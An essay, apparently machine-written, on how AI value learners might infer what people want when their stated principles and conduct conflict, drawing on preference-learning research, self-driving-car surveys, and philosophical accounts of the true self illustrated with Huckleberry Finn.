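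A sensible explanation probably has to be longer, because it must also specify which of her acts were mistakes and how large they were. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would contain many details like this.

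The claim that sensible explanations are longer is only a conjecture, but even if it is false, favoring simpler explanations would not help much. The sensible explanation would then tie with the absurd ones on simplicity. It would also tie with its own opposite, in which Dana has exactly reversed values and a planner that reverses them again, because adding two minus signs hardly lengthens a program.

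The mistake could be serious. Whatever a system did for Dana, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make the outcome at least half as bad as the worst possible one. To avoid this, Armstrong and Mindermann say, a learner needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to value or what counts as a mistake, which it can't get from observation alone. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

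The theorem matters in practice because the evidence doesn't decide between some explanations that sensible people believe, just as it doesn't rule out the absurd ones that nobody would build a system to take seriously. A learner that adopts Batson's explanation over Sie's, and treats "I was the one who got to choose" as an excuse, has assumed that overriding the coin was a mistake by Dana's own standards.

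Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also allows for a learner that does well once it has made modest assumptions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses yes-or-no decisions in which a person must weigh one type of mistake against another, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. Every competent doctor decides alike when the test results are clear, so only decisions made on ambiguous results reveal which mistake a doctor would rather risk. In some uncertain problems, a learner can identify the person's exact preferences even if the person doesn't decide optimally, though the theorem implies that it must still assume something about how people's decisions go wrong.

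### Modelling inconsistent people

One approach is to list in advance the ways people may act against their own preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) begins with someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A system that treated departures from rational choice as random noise would conclude that this person wants to smoke, because random errors would be unlikely to repeat every day.

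Evans and colleagues allow for two kinds of error, false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*. In the second, people divide the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is how impatient they are. With k = 1 and delays in days, 100 dollars today is worth 100, while 110 dollars tomorrow is worth only 55, so people take the 100. But 100 dollars in 30 days is worth about 3.2 and 110 dollars in 31 days about 3.4, so they plan to wait for the 110, then change their minds and take the 100 when the 30th day arrives.

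How people act depends on whether they expect to give in to temptation. In an example by Evans and colleagues, Alice and Beth both prefer a vegetarian cafe to a doughnut shop. Alice, who is "naive", doesn't expect to give in, so she takes the shortest route to the cafe, passes the doughnut shop, and goes in. Beth, who is "sophisticated", knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

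Dana resembles Alice if she flips the coin herself, expecting to follow the result. She resembles Beth if she lets the experimenter flip it because she doesn't trust herself. Evans and colleagues' program could treat this precaution as evidence of what a person values, which a simple count of choices would miss.

To infer what someone wants, the program tries many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, randomness and foresight, and calculates how well each explains the person's route. In one test, the person went to the doughnut shop twice and took the long way round to the cafe once. The program still gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe. A program that did not model impatience (discounting) inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and attributed the trip to the cafe to randomness.

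When Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe. The researchers present this as a majority that agrees with the program, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. But for 27 people out of 50, a 95% interval runs from about 40% to 67%, so we can't tell whether most people would agree. The result does show that many people don't simply count choices, since the person chose doughnuts on two of the three trips.

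People also needed some background before they favoured temptation as an explanation. In another experiment, 120 participants who had already seen the person go to the cafe twice rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for ending up at the doughnut shop. Without this history, other participants more often suggested that the person liked that shop or didn't know about a closer one. A learner that saw Dana only once would also lack this kind of history.

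The method depends on the programmer having thought of the right kind of error. Dana changes her mind because she loses the toss. Discounting probably isn't the cause, since the toss is over in seconds. A program that allowed only for discounting and false beliefs would have to treat her override as noise or infer that she never cared about the toss. If the programmer had included overpowered integrity, the program might infer that she did care.

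The programmer must also decide which part of the model to call the person's preferences. Evans and colleagues treat the values before discounting as what Alice wants, and the discounting as her bias. This is reasonable for doughnuts, but it is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Someone who thinks Alice is right to enjoy the moment could use the same equations and count her impatience among her values.

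### Choices or instructions

A learner can also use what people say. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether choices or statements are more informative. They had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They gave a participant's 13 choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, and the participant's instructions to another copy. Both copies then predicted the participant's choices from 13 new pairs.

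The copy given the choices was right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the copy given the instructions. A copy given no information about the participant was right 65% of the time, so the choices added 9 percentage points and the instructions added 6. Two choices were as informative as the instructions if they came from the harder questions.

People's preferences could be put into words. When Claude wrote instructions based on a participant's choices, another copy of Claude following them was right 73% of the time. But people had difficulty writing equally good instructions themselves and were poor judges of how well they had done. Ellis and Huang asked them whether they wanted the AI agent to use their choices or their instructions. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the more accurate option, which is not significantly better than guessing.

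These averages hide large differences between people. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, and the two worked equally well for the rest. Choices had the largest advantage for people who often violated the standard economic theory of risk, for example by preferring a sure prize to a gamble but switching to the gamble when the odds of both fell by the same factor. Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe.

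This experiment doesn't show that a learner should trust Dana's conduct over her principle. The participants chose between lotteries that affected only their own pay, so they had no rule to break and little reason to present themselves as better than they were. Their instructions were less accurate mainly because their preferences were hard to describe, but Dana can state her principle in one short sentence.

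Ellis and Huang counted a prediction as correct if it matched what the participant later chose. By that measure, an agent that ignored Dana's statement and took the raffle task for her would succeed, and one that obeyed the coin as she had asked would fail. This is sensible for lotteries, where a person's later choice is probably what the person wants. They leave to future research cases where stated and revealed preferences may diverge, for example because people want to look good, and note that a person's true preferences may then be unclear.

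When Ellis and Huang gave an agent both the choices and the instructions, and the two pointed to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang think the difference may reflect how the companies train their models. If so, whether an agent favoured Dana's principle or her conduct could depend on which company made it.

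Gabriel's objections to revealed preferences would apply even if a system could predict people's choices perfectly. People sometimes choose what harms them, and they may want things that would wrong somebody else. An agent that served Dana's revealed preference would leave a stranger with the dull task without considering the stranger's interests. A learner can also infer little from choices about situations that people rarely face, such as emergencies.

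Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, consider neither stated preferences nor those revealed by choices sufficient. People often don't say what they really want, and irrelevant changes in the presentation of options can alter what they choose. They describe a case in which researchers found that people sometimes clicked on more links because they couldn't find the information they needed. A system that treated clicks as preferences would cause these people more of the same frustration.

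Gorman and Armstrong illustrate the potential harm with a simulated service that recommends videos. Users watched videos to the end about 77% of the time when the service used information about both their tastes and their weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers, and about 46% of the time when it always picked the video closest to their tastes. But the first version left users worse off than if they had done something else, while the second left them better off. The simulation can't show how common this is, because Gorman and Armstrong assumed that giving in to a weakness has no value for the user.

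They also give examples of normative assumptions that could help a learner resolve a person's conflicts, such as the rule that moral values matter more than tastes. This rule would settle Dana's case, since fairness is a moral value and liking raffles isn't. But it would also require her to give away every benefit she thinks it would be admirable to share. Few people live this way, and if Sie is right, most don't think they have to.

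### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

What Dana endorses and what she does concern the same choice. People can also seem inconsistent because a learner treats two different choices as one. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) surveyed Americans online about self-driving cars that might have to kill either their passenger or several pedestrians. In the first of six studies, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

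Participants were much less keen to own such a car. In the third study, they imagined riding with another person, such as a family member, and rated how likely they were to buy each type of car. The median rating was 19 for a car that would minimize deaths and 50 for one that would protect its passengers. In the fourth, they divided 100 points between ways of programming a car. The car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but only 33 as a car to buy.

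A person with one fixed set of preferences could give all of these answers, even though they look like a double standard. In a hypothetical town, 1,000 people each own a self-driving car and often walk. Changing one car from protecting its passenger to minimizing deaths adds 1 unit of risk for its owner and removes 10 units in total for the other 999 people. The table compares the risk to one resident, Nora, with what her risk would be if every car protected its passenger.

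| | Everyone else's car protects its passenger | Everyone else's car minimizes deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nora's car protects her | No change | 10 units less |
| Nora's car minimizes deaths | 1 unit more | 9 units less |

Whatever other people buy, Nora is safer in a car that protects her. But she is much safer if everyone has a car that minimizes deaths than if nobody does. If she cares only about her own safety, she should vote for a law that requires everyone to buy a car that minimizes deaths, and refuse to buy one unless the law passes. This is a prisoner's dilemma with 1,000 players. If Nora were less selfish, she might gladly buy one after others had, but she could still reasonably refuse to go first, because she would take on a risk without making the town much safer.

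Nora wants nearly every car in town to minimize deaths, but a learner that saw only her purchase would conclude that she prefers cars that protect their passengers. Her purchase shows what she wants for her own car, given what everyone else is driving. The learner could find out what she wants for the town from her vote.

Her vote does not prove that she has moral principles either. *Moral Decision Making* describes a task by Huang and colleagues in which participants consider a law for self-driving cars without knowing which of ten people they will be. They have a 1 in 10 chance of dying if the law makes the car swerve and a 9 in 10 chance if it makes the car stay on course. Huang and colleagues told participants to answer purely out of self-interest, and a selfish person should choose the law that makes cars swerve.

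But most of Bonnefon and colleagues' participants did not reason as Nora does. Their average rating of whether the law should enforce such sacrifices was below the midpoint of a 100-point scale in every scenario, even when a car could save ten people. They also said they would be much less likely to buy a car the government had regulated in this way (median rating 21) than an unregulated one (59). Wanting a rule that binds everyone therefore can't explain most of their answers.

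One explanation is that participants overlooked what they would gain from such a law because they imagined themselves inside the car, while Nora benefits mostly when she is on foot. Some may also have thought it admirable to sacrifice oneself for ten strangers but wrong for a government to require it. This would be Sie's distinction again, and it would make all three answers consistent.

The law in these questions also didn't bind everyone, because people could avoid it by keeping an ordinary car, so their reluctance to buy a regulated car is not surprising. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed the adoption of safer cars. A later survey in Britain and Japan, *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, similarly found that any compulsory setting reduced the number of British respondents willing to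 buy a driverless car by 20%.

All of these surveys compare one statement with another, since nobody bought a car. Answers about an imagined purchase can depend heavily on how the researcher describes the options. Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, asked 460 people in China which cars they would design and which they would buy:

| How the car decides | Would design it | Would buy it |
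|---|---|---|
| Sacrifices the few to save the many | 56% | 44% |
| Protects its owner at pedestrians' expense | 39% | 42% |
| Protects its owner, but otherwise saves the most pedestrians | 84% | 77% |

People were again less willing to buy a self-sacrificing car than to design one, but they were no more willing to buy the purely selfish car. The most popular car combined the two approaches, but it acts the same as the selfish car when the choice is between its owner and a group of pedestrians. It differs only when pedestrians are the only people at risk, and then following a moral principle poses no risk to the owner.

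This resembles choosing to flip a coin whose result one can ignore, because the owner gets the benefit of the selfish car and a more respectable description. But people may sincerely believe that a car should put its owner first and then save as many others as it can. Sui's description of the selfish car mentioned only sacrificing pedestrians, so participants could reasonably have thought it worse. Everyone also saw the cars in the same order, with the combined one last, which may have affected the ratings.

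The conflict may be milder when the danger is a small risk rather than certain death. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) showed a representative sample of 1,807 Germans a self-driving car travelling between two other road users. Participants could move the car sideways in 99 steps. The middle position gave the lowest chance of a crash, and any crash would kill everyone involved.

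On average, participants moved the self-driving car away from the vehicle with more people in it, which slightly increased the total risk of a crash. They moved it about as far when they imagined riding in it as when it was empty. Most of them probably understood the risk to themselves, since 92% of those in a follow-up study knew that the middle position was the safest for them.

Krügel and Uhl find this surprising given the earlier survey, and suggest that the dilemma may be less severe when people deal with risks. But they asked participants where the car should drive, which is a question about what is right. Bonnefon and colleagues' participants also approved of sacrificing the passenger when they imagined being that passenger, and became reluctant only when asked what they would buy. To test whether small risks remove that reluctance, researchers would have to ask the German participants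 which car they would choose for themselves.

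## Which commitment counts as the person's own

Philosophers debated which of a person's acts and statements show what she values long before researchers wanted to build value learners. This section compares five of their answers by applying each to the same three people.

Dana agrees that the coin should decide, loses the toss and takes the raffle task anyway. Leo, an invented five-year-old modelled on the Boston children, says he should share two of his four stickers, expects to share one, and does. Huckleberry Finn, in Mark Twain's 1884 novel, is a white boy of 13 or 14 travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, an escaped slave. Huck believes that helping Jim means robbing Jim's owner, so he sets out to report Jim. But when two slave hunters ask about the man on his raft, he says the man is white.

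### Judging by conduct

In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), the writer Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson argue that people hide many selfish motives even from themselves, because it is easier to convince others of a story one believes. People say they give to charity in order to help, for example, but they give more when others are watching and seldom check how much good their money does. The book is mainly about hidden motives, but it suggests an argument about values:

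1. What a person values is whatever guides her choices when those choices cost her something.
2. Professing an ideal usually costs little and makes a good impression, so people would profess ideals even if the ideals didn't guide them.
3. So when a professed ideal conflicts with costly conduct, the conduct shows what the person values, and the ideal is largely display.

This describes Dana well if she planned all along to ignore a loss. It fits Leo poorly because he openly predicts that he will fall short of his standard. Huck has no audience when his conscience torments him on the raft, and a boy who wanted to think well of himself would be unlikely to conclude that he was wicked. Leo's and Huck's conduct may still show what they care about most, but their principles don't seem to be for show.

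The main objection is that, under premise 1, temptation and habit count as values. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that revealed preferences mix a person's values with impulse purchases, addiction and social pressure. Someone who puts her career ahead of her relationships looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to what others expect.

A defender of conduct can reply that we should look at more of what a person does. Suppose a woman smokes every day but also pays for a course to help her quit, and throws away her cigarettes every Sunday. An ideal must have affected some choice that involved a sacrifice to count as a value, and her wish to stop qualifies. This requirement is reasonable, and Dana's fairness would meet it if she ever agreed to be bound by a coin flip.

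However, we can't tell from the reply which of the smoker's costly choices to help her with. If we count them, the large majority are choices to smoke. To discount those, we need the normative assumption that her craving is a distortion.

### What a person endorses on reflection

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), describes an addict who craves a drug but also wants to stay off it. The addict isn't neutral between these desires, because he wants the second one to determine what he does. Frankfurt calls this a *second-order volition*, meaning a desire that a particular desire should be the one that moves us to act. His view supports the following argument:

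1. People can want, or not want, a particular desire to move them.
2. When someone acts on a desire that she doesn't want to be moved by, it has overpowered her, much as another person might.
3. The desire she wants to be moved by is therefore more truly her own.
4. So when her conduct goes against a commitment she endorses on reflection, the commitment has more authority than the conduct.

If Dana wants fairness to motivate her, a value learner should help her stick to the result of the coin toss, perhaps by flipping the coin for her. Leo's case is less clear. Frankfurt thought that very young children have no second-order volitions, so Leo may want stickers and know a rule about sharing without caring which one he acts on. Huck does care, and he despises himself for being too weak to turn Jim in, so an assistant that served his endorsed commitment would help him turn Jim in.

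The philosopher Gary Watson asked in *Free Agency* (1975) why a higher-order desire should outrank any other. If Dana wants the raffle ticket and also wants not to act on that desire, calling the second desire higher gives her no reason to follow it. She might even have a third-order desire to stop fretting about fairness.

Frankfurt answered that people can end the series by committing themselves decisively to one of their desires. He later compared this to checking a sum. Someone who has gone over it and found no reason for doubt can stop, though she could always check again. This explains why Dana's reflection needn't go on forever, but not why a decision she made calmly before the toss should outrank an equally decisive one she made after losing.

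Watson preferred to distinguish what people judge to be good from what they merely want. A man who is losing badly at squash may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racket without seeing anything good in doing so. On this view, Leo values sharing if he thinks it is good, whether or not he has any desires about his desires. But the view still implies that Huck values handing Jim over, because he judges that to be right.

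Another objection is that people can endorse a principle without giving anything up, as Dana did when she agreed that the coin should decide. If approval were enough, people could acquire better values just by endorsing them on a questionnaire. Frankfurt can reply that a second-order volition is more than approval, because Dana must want fairness to determine what she does. That would give her a reason to let the experimenter flip the coin, as most of Batson's coin users did when the other task was merely dull.

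This is a good reply, but it means we have to look at Dana's conduct to find out what she endorses. It also doesn't help with Huck, who did act on his endorsement at first. He got into a canoe and started paddling ashore to report his friend.

### When conduct is better than the creed

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, notices that all of Huck's reasons favor turning Jim in. Huck tells himself that Jim's owner never did Huck any harm, and he is shocked to hear that Jim would steal his own children out of slavery. Only his feelings count against turning Jim in. He feels sick when Jim calls him the only friend he has. When the slave hunters question him, Huck tries to tell the truth but can't. He doesn't weigh his feelings against his reasons.

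Bennett sees this as a case of sympathy defeating a bad morality. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit. According to *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (Clarke, 2020), she thinks that travelling with Jim has led Huck to perceive him as a person, though Huck hasn't consciously realised it. If so, Huck helps Jim because Jim is a person, which is also what makes helping him right.

A person's reason for acting matters because people can do the right thing without deserving any credit. In one of Arpaly's examples, a Jewish extremist would like to kill a woman and refrains only because she is Jewish. Arpaly's *Moral Worth* also mentions Flaubert's Emma Bovary, who sews clothes for the poor and sends wood to women in childbirth, though Flaubert doesn't admire her charity.

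Bennett and Arpaly disagree about what moved Huck, but both could accept this argument:

1. A person can respond to something that matters morally, such as a friend's suffering, without having a principle that tells him to.
2. The principles he does have may be bad ones that he picked up from the people around him and never examined.
3. If he breaks a bad principle because of such a response, his act isn't just weakness or luck, since it shows something he cares about.
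4. So his conduct can express better values than his creed.

Sie gives some support to premise 1 by comparing morality to traffic. We learn much about both by taking part, and we can do well in either without being able to state the rules we follow.

Philosophers disagree about whether Huck deserves praise for helping Jim. James Montmarquet argues that Huck doesn't, because he never believes that he should help, while *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends the view that Huck deserves praise. A value learner can leave that question open, since Huck could care about Jim either way.

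The argument doesn't excuse Dana, because the raffle ticket is no more important than treating a stranger fairly. She would resemble Huck if she won the toss, heard that the other participant had just had bad news, and gave away the raffle task even though she thought it wrong to interfere with a fair result. Leo likes the stickers, which is a good reason to keep some, but no better than his reason for sharing.

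Clarke objects that Huck's later behaviour doesn't fit either reading. Towards the end of the novel, Jim is held in a cabin from which Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily free him, but they spend three weeks acting out an escape from an adventure story. They fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders, and hide a piece of candlestick in Jim's food, which damages his teeth. Huck is pleased with how well the trick worked. Even in the chapter that Bennett and Arpaly admire, Huck feels sorry for the man who owns Jim's children but not for the children. Clarke concludes that bad principles can distort sympathy, so sympathy can't reliably correct them.

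Clarke also argues that Huck's lie to the slave hunters doesn't show exactly what he values. Huck may have sensed that Jim is a person just like himself, or only that Jim deserves somewhat better treatment than other slaves. Either would explain the lie equally well, so an observer who infers that Huck believes in equality goes beyond the evidence.

Bennett can answer part of this. He says we shouldn't always follow our sympathies, and that we need principles for when they fail. After lying to the slave hunters, Huck decides to stop bothering about right and wrong and just do whatever is handiest. He therefore has no principle to stop him when Tom suggests tormenting Jim, which is the kind of danger Bennett warns about. But Huck's principles wouldn't have helped when he sympathised with the slave owner, because he sympathised with the owner as a result of those principles.

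Bennett's other examples show that conduct isn't always better than principle. A mother may rightly overcome her pity for a sick, screaming child and hand him to the doctor. Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, described mass murder as a burdensome duty. Bennett attributes Himmler's nausea and stomach convulsions to the conflict between his sympathies and his principles. Himmler's conduct matched his principles, and his feelings were better than both. To decide whether to trust a person's feelings or principles, we have to judge which are better, and we can judge only by our own moral standards. Bennett acknowledges this by defining a bad morality as one whose principles he deeply disapproves of.

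### The true self that observers see

Many readers will see Dana's true self in her principle but Huck's in his conduct. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that observers are more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they consider good than in behaviour they consider bad.

One study described a man whose feelings about homosexuality conflicted with what he believed on reflection. In one version, he felt distaste for gay people but believed homosexuality was acceptable. In the other, he wanted to sleep with men but believed homosexuality was wrong. Liberals tended to count the man's belief as part of his true self only when he accepted homosexuality, and conservatives only when he condemned it. Neither group consistently favored reflection or feeling.

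Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the earlier studies with 803 Americans, after reviewers had approved their plan. Participants read about people who had changed for the better or the worse, for example in how they treated ethnic minorities, and rated how far each person was now being true to the deepest part of themselves. On a nine-point scale, ratings averaged 6.81 for good changes and 5.23 for bad ones.

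Participants had to say whether a change came from the true self, a "surface self" learned from society, or neither. They attributed 68% of the good changes and 54% of the bad ones to the true self. So people are willing to believe that someone is bad deep down, but less readily than they believe that someone is good.

Participants also read about changes that liberals or conservatives would favour, such as a sexist who came to believe in equality or an atheist who became religious. They rated, again on a nine-point scale, whether something deep within the person had always been calling them to change:

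| Participants | Changes towards liberal values | Changes towards conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

This political effect was much larger than in the original study. Partial eta squared, a measure of how much variation an effect accounts for, rose from 0.04 to 0.35. The same measure for the general preference for good changes fell from 0.39 to 0.20 when participants had to choose where a change came from. Conservatives may be more partisan than they appear in the table, because one of the "liberal" changes was from greed to generosity, which many conservatives would welcome.

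When people agree that a change came from deep within someone, they might only be expressing approval of the change, not a belief about that person's psychology. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) asked a more direct question in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*. Their 54 students read about a man who believes in one thing, sometimes gives in to feelings that pull him the other way, and wishes he could stop. Some students read that he believed in racial equality but felt drawn towards discrimination. Others read a story loosely based on Huckleberry Finn, in which he believed in discrimination but felt drawn towards equality.

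The students then rated whether he "actually values" what his feelings drew him towards, from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree). The average was 4.41 when his feelings favoured equality and 6.63 when they favoured discrimination. His feelings and beliefs were related in the same way in both stories, and the students' ratings of how far each drew him towards the act barely differed. So observers' own values seem to affect what they think someone else values. But the experiment was small, and with an average of 4.41, the students only leaned towards agreeing that the Huck-like man valued equality.

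The tendency doesn't seem to be just American. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* reports it in several cultures, and even among people with a low opinion of humanity.

These studies don't prove that readers are wrong about Huck. But if there is a fact about a man's true self, at least one group is mistaken when liberals and conservatives disagree about it. Anyone who decides for another person which value is really theirs should expect to make the same kind of mistake.

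As a precaution, we can imagine a case with the moral positions reversed. Suppose Ruth believes on principle that people should always put themselves first. She wins the raffle task, feels sorry for the stranger and gives it away, then regrets being so weak. If we say that Dana's real value is her principle but Ruth's is her generosity, we are relying on our view that generosity is better than selfishness, not on a general rule about principles and conduct. That view may be correct, but it is a moral judgment about the two women rather than a discovery about their minds.

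Someone who always trusted conduct, or always trusted reflection, would treat Dana and Ruth the same way. But neither rule is attractive in every case. A person who always trusted conduct would give the smoker her cigarettes, and one who always trusted reflection would help Huck report Jim.

### What a better-informed person would want

Perhaps the person could correct the mistake, so that no observer has to. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and chooses box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. If we know that it is in box B, we give him what he wants by handing him B. Yudkowsky proposes that a powerful AI should treat people's wishes in general this way:

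1. People choose and endorse some things only because they lack facts or haven't thought for long enough.
2. They generally want to avoid such mistakes, and many of them also wish they were better people.
3. So the system should follow what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wish they were.

The proposal concerns humanity as a whole, and "coherent" refers to acting where people's extrapolated wishes agree. But the argument also applies to a single person.

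Yudkowsky's formula seems well suited to Huck, whose belief in slavery depends partly on false beliefs about black people. Huck has been taught that they don't miss their families as white people do, and he believes this until he overhears Jim grieving for his wife and children. If he knew more and thought harder, he might come to reject slavery. But Huck wishes he were a different sort of boy. He blames his failure to report Jim on a bad upbringing, so if he were more the person he wishes he were, he would have turned Jim in. Two parts of the formula therefore lead to opposite conclusions. The result could depend on whether we give Huck the facts before or after asking what sort of person he wants to be.

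More facts might not be enough either. Late in the novel, Jim gives up a chance to escape so he can stay with Tom, who has been shot. Huck concludes that Jim is "white inside". As Clarke explains, this lets Huck respect Jim while still believing that slavery is right for everyone else.

The other participant in Batson's experiments didn't exist, so a fully informed Dana could have taken the raffle task with a clear conscience. That surely doesn't tell us which commitment is her own. We have to leave some facts out of what she knows, and choosing which ones requires a judgment about what is relevant. Edelman and colleagues similarly criticize theories that correct people's preferences, since nothing in the preferences themselves determines what counts as full information.

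We can guess at Leo's extrapolated wish from the older children in Boston, who shared more. But a learner that gave away two of his stickers because he would approve at eight would be taking them from a five-year-old who wants them now. Yudkowsky calls the difficulty of explaining an extrapolated wish to the present person "distance", and at Leo's age three years is a great distance.

A more basic objection is that the wish to be better may itself be for show. Suppose Dana says she wishes she were fairer, but she says it because it sounds good. If we then decide what she values by imagining her as more like the person she claims she wants to be, we are relying on a wish she only pretends to have.

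The best reply is that a Dana who knew more would also know more about her own motives. If she saw that she only wanted to be admired for fairness, she might drop the wish or decide that she wanted to be fair after all. We could test how serious she is now by offering her a change that would make her abide by every fair coin toss, provided nobody ever found out. Someone who only wanted to look fair would have no reason to accept.

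No such offer exists, but the anonymous, binding coin flip comes close for a single choice. Most people's wishes to be better are probably mixed, and a person who starts out wanting admiration may come to care about fairness itself. We would then have to decide whether that concern was hers all along or a new value the extrapolation gave her.

### Keeping both commitments

The remaining possibility is to stop looking for a single real value. In 2011, Joshua Knobe discussed Mark Pierpont, an evangelical Christian who preached against homosexuality while being attracted to men. According to a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, one could say that his sexual urges reveal his real self or, with most philosophers, that his deeply held commitments do. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) quotes a reply from the writer Noah Millman, who thinks Pierpont himself would say that "the 'real' him is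 the one in conflict".

Stuart Armstrong has turned a similar idea into a plan for value learning. His *Research Agenda v0.9: Synthesising a human's preferences into a utility function* (2019) suggests collecting a person's many partial preferences, including preferences about which preferences to have, and combining them with weights. The argument for doing this is roughly:

1. Dana's desire for the raffle task and her desire to be fair both belong to her, and both affect what she thinks, feels or does.
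2. Nothing in her behaviour shows that only one of them is a real value.
3. A learner that discards either one may therefore lose something she cares about.
4. So the learner should keep both, give them weights, and ask her when it is unsure.

The difficulty is choosing the weights. In an earlier example, the raffle task was worth 10 to Dana and abiding by a fair toss was worth 6. If the learner uses these figures unchanged, it will recommend overriding the coin after a loss, as she already does. If it multiplies the value of fairness by m because she endorses fairness on reflection, it will recommend obeying the coin when 6m is greater than 10, which means m must be above about 1.67. Behaviour can't determine m, because m represents how much authority reflection should have, and Frankfurt and his critics disagree about that.

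The learner can avoid some of this difficulty by acting earlier. With these figures, Dana prefers a binding toss to taking the raffle task openly, even if endorsement adds no weight (m = 1). So if the learner offered to flip the coin for her, it could satisfy both of her commitments fairly well without deciding how much reflection should count. This might not work if she cared much less about fairness.

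Asking Dana could help, but her answer may depend on when the learner asks. Before the toss she might say "hold me to it", and after losing she might say the opposite. Armstrong suggests relying on short hypothetical questions, because lengthy persuasion could change what a person prefers instead of revealing it. Dana's two answers wouldn't resolve the original conflict, but the learner would at least know that she has one.

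Leo is easier to ask, since he can say what he should do and what he expects to do without trying to reconcile the two. The learner could ask whether he would like help sharing the second sticker. If he says no, the learner has little reason to take the sticker from him. If he says he wants to share but always changes his mind when he sees the stickers, it could offer to put two in an envelope first.

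But if the learner keeps both commitments, it would have to count prejudice among the values of the man in the experiment who believed in racial equality but felt drawn towards discrimination. Armstrong can reply that preferences about preferences should settle this. The man wishes he could get rid of the feeling, so the learner can give it little or no weight. But Huck also regards his compassion for Jim as a weakness, so under the same rule the learner would ignore it. If the learner relies only on what people endorse, it can't discount the prejudice and keep the compassion. It must also assume that compassion is better than prejudice, and its designers should state that assumption openly, because people easily mistake their own values for somebody else's true self.

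Asking Huck wouldn't solve the problem either. If the learner asked him as he was paddling away from the raft, he would probably say that he wanted to report Jim. The learner could reasonably wait, since Huck can still report Jim tomorrow but can't undo it afterwards. But even if Huck never changed his mind, Jim's wish to be free would be a good reason for the learner not to help him.
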